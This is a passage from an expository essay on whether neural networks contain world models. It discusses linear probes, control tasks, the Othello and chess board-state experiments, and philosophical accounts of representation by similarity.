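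The perfect network's output depends only on where the walker is, so a probe for position should satisfy the equation on every ordinary input. It would do so even if the network contained two copies of the position and the probe read the one that later layers don't use. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the equation on activations that no ordinary input produces, which an intervention can supply. Editing the unused copy would change the probe's reading but not the network's predictions.

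Radford and colleagues made such an edit by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron. At one value the network wrote negative reviews, and at another it wrote positive ones. The neuron is a causal model of one aspect of the output, though not a complete one, since sentiment does not determine the next character. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear. Grammar is another case where what can be read from a model differs from what the model uses. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that the results of probing language models for syntax did not explain how well the models did on targeted syntax tests.

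Finally, a *local* world model satisfies the conditions only in part of the world. Li and colleagues take their example from an experiment by Jacob Andreas and others, who gave language models short descriptions of actions in a narrow setting. In one version, which Andreas describes in *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the text listed the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions for pouring and mixing them. A linear probe could often recover what each beaker held at the end. There is no evidence that the network uses this model of beakers when it processes text about something else, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at most.

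### How a linear probe can fit anything

Requiring a linear probe does not dispose of Newman's problem. Suppose that a network has only two activations, with the values (0, 0) for a mug, (1, 0) for a key and (0, 1) for a coin. Somebody assigns these objects the positions 4, 1 and 5 at random. The probe

ŷ = 4 − 3x₁ + x₂

gets all three right, and a similar probe exists for any other assignment.

A linear probe on d activations has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant b. Fitting it to n items means solving n linear equations. These have a solution for any labels if the items' activations, each with a 1 appended for the constant, are linearly independent, which is possible only if n is at most d + 1. Newman's argument requires only enough objects, while this version requires enough dimensions, which neural networks usually have. If each walk lasted five moves, there would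 be fewer than 243 possible walks. If the walker network also had 512 activations, like the Othello network, a linear probe could probably fit any labels for all of these walks, whether they were the walker's positions or random numbers.

With more items than adjustable numbers, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but a good one can still be meaningless. If the labels are random, the average R² on the examples used for fitting is

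d / (n − 1)

With 512 activations and 1,025 examples, pure noise gives a score of 0.5.

### Held-out data and control tasks

Held-out data catches this kind of fit, since memorised random labels don't help with new items. But memorisation can still help when new examples repeat parts of the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 tags such as singular noun or adjective. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every context. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Held-out sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences, so the memorised tags carry over. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the gap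 between a probe's score on the part-of-speech task and its score on the control.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two probes score almost equally on real tags, but the larger one can memorise far more, so its extra tenth of a percentage point is poor evidence of anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, so we can't assume a probe is weak because it is linear.

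Selectivity also changed the comparison between networks. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo in which the layers that process context were untrained. A linear probe got 96.3 per cent of real tags right on this version and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer, so training barely improved accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

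*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are an odd standard for language, because the best solution to one is pure memorisation. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where a control task seems to give the wrong result. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite. This may be because the score on random tags depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so that a complicated probe adds to the total.

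How well a control task works depends on how well its designer guesses the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles this well. Its probes predict whether copying an activation pattern out of a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover a correct answer. Patterns from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a pattern's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among patterns from the same point, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between patterns and labels. All 50 main probes beat that control.

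Even a well-chosen control does not show that a model is learned in Li and colleagues' sense, because a probe can have the highest possible selectivity with no network involved. A linear probe trained on the walker's bare list of moves gets every position right, but if each list had a random label instead, the probe would do no better than chance on new lists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property being probed.

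Probes on the input are hard to compare with probes on the activations because the input and the activations may differ greatly in size. For example, five moves coded with three numbers each make 15 input numbers, compared with 512 activations. Li and colleagues suggest using a random control function, which is untrained and turns the input into as many numbers as the network does. If a probe can read M equally well from those random numbers, training has not made M easier to read.

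This comparison matters because random functions can do very well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden quantities through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 activations, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly on test data. They propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the hidden quantities explain. The hidden quantities explained about 20 per cent in the untrained network and 99 per cent in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. In DINOv3, a vision model, the positions of figures in a drawn scene explained 18 per cent, against 2 per cent in an untrained copy. A probe can therefore score highly even when a network's activations mostly vary for other reasons. A low share does not show that a property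 is unimportant, though, because a network might depend heavily on something that explains little of the variation in its activations.

### Approximate models and the effects of actions

Real networks almost never satisfy the equations exactly. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation and say that what counts as good depends on context, without giving a threshold. In the beaker experiment, the probe recovered the exact state of about 76 per cent of the beakers, compared with 63 per cent for a rule that assumes no beaker ever changes. Critics then found that much of the remaining success could come from remembering whether the word "empty" had applied to a beaker, although Andreas says that none of the simple rules he and his colleagues tried did quite as well as the probe. The probe's margin over the best simple rule is more informative than its score. Li and colleagues would call this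 evidence for a world model that partly explains the network's behaviour, alongside cruder shortcuts. That is reasonable, but without a threshold, two researchers could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

The definition also deliberately omits something larger, the effects of actions, which many researchers consider the main point of a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats predicting these effects as the core of a world model. A state that a probe can read also doesn't fit any of the three categories discussed in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which are renderers that produce predicted observations, simulators that carry states forward, and planners that choose actions.

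Li and colleagues place their definition at the level of the map on Andreas's scale of solar-system models, below the orrery, which has moving planets, and the gravitational simulator. Even an orrery has the existing orbits built into its gears, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would require taking it apart. A simulator can show this, but it takes more computation and more work to set up.

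To reach the orrery, the definition would need a further condition. Let T(w, a) be the state of the world after action a, and let T_M do the same job inside the model. Then

φ₁(T(w, a)) = T_M(φ₁(w), a)

Acting and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying and then acting. With this condition, M would be a homomorphic image in the strict sense, because the mapping would preserve how actions change the state. The walker's position satisfies the condition, and so does parity. The network would also have to compute T_M itself. It gives stronger evidence of this by working out the result of a move nobody has made than by updating its estimate as real moves arrive.

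In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way, and somewhat higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. One of his reasons is that editing a model to represent Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple doesn't change what it represents about Google, the company he actually runs. Andreas compares the edit to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

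## Board positions read out of and edited inside game-playing models

Isomorphism is easier to test on a board game than on a city, because the rules fix most of the target's structure. A short program can also work out the true position after any list of moves, so researchers can count a probe's errors exactly. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommended chess for studying language models partly because the exact state of its world is known. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then chose Othello, which has simpler rules but far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

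### How discs change colour

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc then flips to that colour, and a filled square never becomes empty.

Because of these flips, a list of moves does not show the colours directly. If the rows are labelled A to H and the columns 1 to 8, D4 and E5 start black, while D5 and E4 start white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, it traps D5 between C6 and E4 and turns it back to white. If White replies at C4 instead, D5 stays black. The network has to get D5's colour right even though D5 never appears in its input, since nobody can play on a square that is occupied from the start.

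Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, describe a game of this kind by its starting board B₀, a rule V that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule U that gives the new board after a move m:

Bₜ₊₁ = U(m, Bₜ)

The simplest way for the network to predict a legal move would be to apply U after every move and then apply V. Whether the network contains anything like Bₜ is a separate question from whether it contains anything like U.

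### Reading the board and changing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between human players, holding back a fifth of the human games for testing. On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the first network, 5.17 per cent for the second and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a network on random games that never opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

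Their linear probes, which labelled each square black, white or empty, did badly, with a best error rate of 20.4 per cent, against 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. The two rates may be so close because probes can get much of their accuracy from identifying empty squares. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colours of the rest would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. Identifying them requires only a list of the squares played, and even a network with random weights preserves much of that list.

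A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, reduced the error rate to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 25.4 per cent on an untrained network. So although such a probe might in principle have computed the board position itself, the trained network must have done most of the computation.

The researchers then edited the board by picking one square and adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information and partly undid the change. For an edited position with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Half of the 2,000 test cases used positions that no legal game can reach, so they could not have appeared in training.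 The edits worked at least as well on these positions as on ordinary ones.

They also edited each square in turn and recorded how much this lowered the probability of a particular move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was predicting the moves of people trying to win.

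### "Mine" and "yours"

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda and colleagues showed that it was linear, using the same network but labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

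In the example above, D5 is white when Black is to move, then black when White is to move, then white again when Black is to move. It flips twice and is "yours" throughout. D4 stays black, but its label goes from "mine" to "yours" and back. To convert between the two descriptions, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is:

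c = m × p

A linear probe can only add weighted inputs, so it cannot compute this product even if both m and p are linearly readable. For the same reason, it cannot read the walker's parity from a list of moves. The earlier probe probably succeeded because it was nonlinear and could multiply.

The new probe also made editing easier. The weights for each label form a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of that direction was enough to change a disc. The table below gives the average number of errors per position, including those for the unedited network's predictions when scored against the edited board.

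| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc in a reachable position (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc in an unreachable position (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The two descriptions contain the same information once we include whose turn it is, so they are isomorphic in the logician's sense. Isomorphism alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either. They differ only when researchers restrict the mapping to linear functions, so the early negative result depended on the labels as well as the network. More generally, a linear probe can fail because the network lacks the information or because the researcher chose the wrong description.

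The opposite worry, that researchers could keep trying descriptions until one happens to fit, is not very serious here, because the new labels are as simple as the old ones and the edits test them independently. The new labels also suit the rules, which treat the players alike. A move is legal when a line of "yours" ends in "mine", so a network that uses these labels needs one set of rules instead of the two it would need with black and white.

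In other cases, it may be less clear which quantity a network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a perfectly linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. People tend to think of distance as the basic quantity, but it may not be basic in the network's calculation.

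### Relations between squares

An ordinary linear probe classifies each of the board's 64 squares separately, with three possible labels per square, which gives 192 directions. The probe does not specify that C5 is next to D5, but an isomorphism has to preserve such relations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues plotted their probes' weights in three dimensions and saw a rough grid, with neighbouring squares close together. An untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, and the researchers suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

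Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for more structure than this. Their probe gives each square s a list of numbers rₛ and each label c a list f_c, and both stay the same in every position. A linear function turns the activations into a matrix B, which records what is on each square. The score for label c on square s is

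rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe was 99 per cent accurate with 52 numbers per square and two per label. When plotted, the lists of numbers for the squares lay on a saddle-shaped surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible. Swapping one label for another in B and translating the change back into activations produced almost no errors in the predicted moves.

This is a fairly small step towards an isomorphism with the whole board. With 64 numbers per square, the new probe can imitate any set of ordinary linear probes, so its success at that size would not be evidence of shared structure. Reducing the number to 52 restricts the probe only mildly. The plot is more interesting because the probe was given no information about which squares were neighbours, though correlations between neighbours might again explain part of the result.

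Chawla and colleagues tested isomorphism more directly. They trained a single network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, making the two games isomorphic by design. They compared the probes for the two games by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.03, so the two boards looked unrelated, but it rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation.

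That number is less impressive than it looks, since the best rotation also brings random probes to 0.68. But the researchers then found one rotation that mapped the network's activations for ordinary games onto those for scrambled games. When they applied it to new games, at every layer except the last, the network then predicted the corresponding scrambled moves almost perfectly. A mapping built from a list of matched pairs, like the ones in Newman's argument, would not have worked on new games.

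### Agreement between seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used a similar alignment to compare different networks. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. In the abstract, they report "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding" and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes.

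To compute the measure, the researchers run two networks on Othello games and look for a linear mapping from one network's activations to the other's. In the supervised version, they specify which activations belong to the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they leave out this information and train a second program to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while adjusting the mapping to make the two harder to distinguish. The score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped and real activations, and it ranges from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent in the unsupervised version.

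These scores compare two networks with each other, without reference to the true board, so two networks that merely kept similar records of the moves could also score highly. The alignment also used versions of the networks trained on only 20,000 games. The highest score came from BART and Mistral, and on random games both versions chose an illegal move about a third of the time. If networks that have not learned the rules can be 97 per cent similar, the similarity is poor evidence that they share a correct board. The original probes and edits remain much better evidence.

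### Chess

Random Othello games are unusually clean data, and Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had been trained on too few games. He trained an eight-layer and a sixteen-layer network on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as the Othello network had, written in ordinary chess notation and read one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

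A chess square has 13 possible states: empty, or occupied by one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes on the trained network identified the state correctly 99.6 per cent of the time on new games, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes do not need to multiply by whose turn it is.

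For the edits, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent. The share was low before the edit mostly because the network still moved the missing piece.

The edit changed which squares the network treated as empty, rather than merely discouraging it from moving the removed piece. Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only because the piece had gone, such as moves onto the square it used to occupy. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

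A network trained on human games can also improve its predictions by tracking the players' skill, which is not shown on the board. A linear probe distinguished strong players' games from weak players' games 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen also had the larger network play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised its win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, perhaps because the strange positions otherwise led the network to predict the moves of weak players.

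All these networks were trained only on games. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling a language model's* (2026) reported fitting 737 linear probes for chess to general-purpose language models that had no further training on chess. The probes worked well on a Qwen model and much worse on a Mistral model, though still much better than random. Beating random is a low bar because probes can do well even on untrained networks, but the result suggests that a language model can encode some of a game's state without specialising in that game.

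### How the network computes the board

The Othello network cannot track a game as a person would, by updating the full board after each move. Every move passes through the same eight layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only in layer 6, the early layers cannot use it when they process move 21. Updating the full board one move at a time would take about one layer per move, and a game can last 60 moves.

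The network can easily work out which squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that first-layer attention heads, which copy information between moves, pass along which squares players have already used. Halfway through that layer, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding. The network also has directions for the discs that the latest move flipped.

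Working out the discs' colours is harder. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, Adam Karvonen and others, 2024) examines individual neurons in OthelloGPT. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are full, one neuron in an early layer pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because the move at A4 may well have flipped the discs next to it. But the neuron checks only whether the squares are full, not whose discs are on them, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the error. Its rule also applies only to this part of the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many such local rules, though they could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside them.

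The same post found a similar patchwork in how the model computes legal moves from the board. It counts 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs ending in one of the player's own. Neurons in the middle and later layers recognised about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees achieved an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, so more than half the neurons in that layer do not fit a simple rule well. The team then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, moves that depended on that pattern fell below one per cent of their original probability in 7.7 per cent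 of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent for moves that were legal because of a different pattern. The network therefore uses these rules, but a move rarely depends entirely on one group of neurons.

Local rules are not the only way around the limit on layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements. They found no sign that the models worked through the rearrangements one by one. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs into fours, and so on:

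a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. Along the way, such a model stores the combined effect of a stretch of moves rather than the state at any particular moment. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar pairing method for the rest. These models usually did worse on longer sequences. Even the order of the training examples could affect which method a model learned.

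*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same pairing trick for computing parity and notes that transformers, the networks used in all these experiments, often develop such shortcuts. The trick suits rearrangements because any two combine into one that is no more complicated. The combined effect of two Othello moves is much harder to summarise because it depends on the discs already on the board. This may be one reason the Othello network relies on so many local rules, and a comment on the 2024 post suggests that such rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

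### Whether a patchwork can be a world model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced world models as understandable models of the process that produces the training sequences. By that standard, a network needs something that corresponds to the rules, and a collection of local rules of thumb seems to fall short. Chawla and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only an internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed. The isomorphism account also requires only that the vehicle match the target, regardless of how the match came about. For example, a photograph of an Othello board shows the position correctly, although nothing in the camera follows the rules of Othello.

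The main argument for requiring more is reliability. A program that applies U and V never makes a mistake, whereas rules of thumb that work together on ordinary games might fail together on unusual ones. The success of edits on unreachable positions does not rule this out, because it tests only the step from the board to the legal moves. A neuron that recognises a line of discs responds to a few squares, whether or not the rest of the board could have arisen in a real game. A set of rules of thumb would therefore pass this test too.

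For that step, the contrast between a patchwork and the true rule is also weaker than it sounds, because a complete list of the 1,036 patterns would be the legality rule, written out square by square. The list would be inelegant, but it would give the right answer on every board. The step from the moves to the board is different. The rule for A4 described above is false in some positions and works only because other neurons correct it. The patchwork objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that the network has learned U than against the claim that it represents Bₜ.

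Chawla and colleagues provide some evidence that networks handle the state and the rules separately. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network used nearly the same directions to represent both boards, and a small group of components in the middle layers encoded which game was in progress. Before the moves had settled which game it was, 48 per cent of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one game went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing those components one way raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1 per cent. The network therefore contains something that selects between rules, but this falls short of a general procedure for applying them.

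A better test for U would be to flip a disc in the activations, add another move, and check whether the next board takes the flipped disc into account. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, edited the activations only for the last move and looked at the very next prediction. The network works out each board from the whole list of moves, so it would probably lose much of such an edit at the next move. If so, it would have a board but could not carry an altered one forward, and on Andreas's scale that board would be a map the network keeps redrawing rather than an orrery.

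### Learned, emergent and causal

The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025 concerns states, so the patchwork does not prevent a model from meeting it. Whether a square is empty does not count as *learned*, because a weighted sum of the moves already gives the answer. The colours very probably do count, because a linear probe on the list of moves could recover who placed each disc but not how many times it had flipped since. Nanda and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is less helpful here than it should be, because they report an accuracy of about 35 per cent for that network, which a probe could beat by labelling every square empty. The ideal comparison would be a linear probe that predicts "mine" and "yours" from the list of moves alone, with each move marked with the player who made it. The comparison with an untrained network is clearer in chess, where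 probe accuracy is 99.6 per cent for the trained network and about 75 per cent for an untrained one.

The board is also *emergent*, since the output does not determine it. If a move is legal, its square is empty and some line of discs leads away from it, but many discs do not affect which moves are legal. Lee and colleagues had to check that each edit changed the set of legal moves, because different boards can have the same set. By contrast, *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, trains networks to track the exact board, so a board found inside one would not count as emergent.

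The edits are strong evidence that the board representation is *causal*, and they follow the recommendation to test activations that no ordinary input produces. In the network trained on random games, the representation is close to causally complete, because the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability and so depends only on the board. It cannot be complete in a network trained on human games, because the players' skill also affects the next move.

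Even the random-game network does not seem to rely only on its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal anyway. Edits to the board representation still worked in these late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may first predict moves from simpler cues and then correct them using the board, or it may run several methods in parallel.

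## Similarity as a condition on representation

The best linear probe for the Othello network classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, which leaves about one wrong square in every four boards. On a strict isomorphism account, the network does not represent a board with one wrong square at all, even though the other 63 are right. On the similarity account, it can still represent that board, because similarity comes in degrees.

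### Giere's account

The philosopher Ronald Giere was for decades the account's leading defender. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, argues that a model represents nothing by itself. Scientists do the representing, and a full description of what they do has this form:

S uses X to represent W for purposes P

Here S is a scientist or a group of scientists, X is the model and W is some part of the world. The scientist picks out features of X and claims that they are similar, to some degree, to features of W. James Watson built a model of DNA from tin and cardboard, but he claimed only that its physical structure was similar to DNA's. The angles in the model differed slightly from the real bonding angles, but nobody doubted that they were close enough to show a double helix.

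The appropriate model depends on the scientist's purpose. A scientist who studies water flowing through pipes treats it as a continuous fluid, while one who studies the jittering of pollen grains in water treats it as a collection of molecules. Giere sees no conflict between these models and no need for a general measure of similarity. For a weight on a spring, for example, the scientist calculates the period of the bounce from the model and compares it with the measured period.

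The scientist's claim is about W and can be false, so this account gives representation a direction and allows for misrepresentation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the scientist's claim alone now connects the model to its target, and similarity determines only how accurate the model is. Structuralists who retreat to the modest thesis about isomorphism are in much the same position.

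### Weisberg's measure

*Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg, 2012) tries to explain what makes a model more or less similar to its target. Its example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built in the 1970s with dimes and nickels on a chessboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are the same kind of coin. Coins placed at random end up heavily segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model is not isomorphic to Philadelphia, but it might still be similar to it.

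Weisberg lists the features that scientists consider relevant and sorts them into attributes, which are states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the rules that produce them. Let Mₐ and Mₘ be the model's attributes and mechanisms, and let Tₐ and Tₘ be the target's. If every feature has equal weight, the similarity of model to target is

S = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|)

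The top counts the features that model and target share. The bottom adds those that only one of them has. Suppose the list has seven features:

| Feature | Kind | Model | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated clusters | attribute | yes | yes |
| Small clusters grow into large ones | attribute | yes | yes |
| Perfectly regular grid | attribute | yes | no |
| Neighbourhoods of unequal size | attribute | no | yes |
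| People move if too few neighbours are like them | mechanism | yes | yes |
| Everybody has the same 30 per cent threshold | mechanism | yes | no |
| House prices limit who can move where | mechanism | no | yes |

Three of the seven are shared, so S = 3/7, or about 0.43. A scientist can also change the weights to suit the purpose. Someone who only wants to show how segregation could arise needs a model with the right attributes and any plausible mechanism. Weisberg's formula for this purpose is |Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ|), which gives 2/3.

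Unlike homomorphism, the measure allows both abstraction (features that only the target has) and pretence (features that only the model has), though each lowers the score. If a map of Lisbon shows 100 streets and puts one in the wrong place, it shares 99 street positions with the city. One other position is only on the map and another is only in the city, so the score is 99/101, or about 0.98.

Separating attributes from mechanisms may also explain why people disagree about whether the Othello network has a world model. The network scores very well on attributes but, because it uses a patchwork of local rules, probably much worse on mechanisms. People may agree on both scores but give mechanisms different weights.

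The formula treats a feature as either shared or not shared, so a street one metre out of place lowers the similarity score as much as a street one kilometre out of place. Wendy Parker has objected that models often have features that are merely close to the target's. An older, geometric account handles this better. It places each object at a point in a space, with one dimension for each feature, and treats nearby points as similar. Philosophers have thought this unrealistic for scientific models, because many features have no numerical value. Activations are lists of numbers, so this objection does not apply to the network's side of the comparison.

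### Anything resembles anything

The most influential case against relying on similarity is Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). A red square resembles a green square in shape and a red circle in colour, so which two of the three are most alike depends on the respect chosen for comparison. With some ingenuity, one can find a resemblance between any two things. Toon's *Similarity and Scientific Representation* (2012) notes that the printed name "D.N.A." and the molecule both contain carbon and are both smaller than five centimetres.

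Giere and Weisberg accept this, and reply that scientists always specify the respects in which a model is similar to its target. That answers Goodman, but the similarity score now depends on how they specify them. If somebody replaces "segregated clusters" in the table with ten separate features, one for each of ten districts, the model shares 12 of 16 features with the city. Its similarity rises from 0.43 to 0.75, although neither the model nor the city has changed. Weisberg accepts this dependence because he thinks the relation between a model and the world involves the modeller's goals. He expects background theory to settle the weights in the best cases, and scientists to disagree reasonably where theory is weak.

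Symmetry is another common objection, because similarity seems to run both ways and representation does not. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that similarity judgements need not be symmetric. His subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. The formula in Tversky (1977), *Features of Similarity*, on which Weisberg's is based, allows for this:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

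A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose f counts features, and people think of three features that both countries have, one that only North Korea has, and five that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 4 − 0.2 = −1.2.

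Asymmetric similarity still doesn't explain what a representation is about. Everything is fully similar to itself, yet most things don't represent themselves. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Something besides similarity has to connect a representation to its target. For scientific models, Giere's scientist can supply that connection. For activations, the most likely candidate is again the history of training.

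### Representational similarity analysis

An activation pattern for the word "red" is not red, so a researcher cannot simply list the features that it shares with the colour. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain activity, and in 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a way round it called representational similarity analysis. It compares the similarities among the vehicles with the similarities among the targets:

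1. Choose a set of items, such as colour words.
2. Record the network's activations for each item, and compute how similar they are for every pair of items.
3. Compute how similar the targets are for every pair, using an independent measure such as perceived colour difference.
4. Correlate the two lists of similarities.
5. Shuffle the items in one list and repeat, to find out what score chance alone would give.

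For the fourth step, researchers often use Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the similarities:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

Suppose that people see red and orange as the most alike, red and blue as less alike, and orange and blue as the least alike. The network also puts red and orange first, but it ranks orange and blue above red and blue. The two rankings agree on two of the three possible comparisons between these pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

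This is in effect a graded version of the isomorphism test, with similarity as the only relation. It has no weights to adjust, so unlike a linear probe, it cannot fit arbitrary labels.

### Colour words and perceived colour

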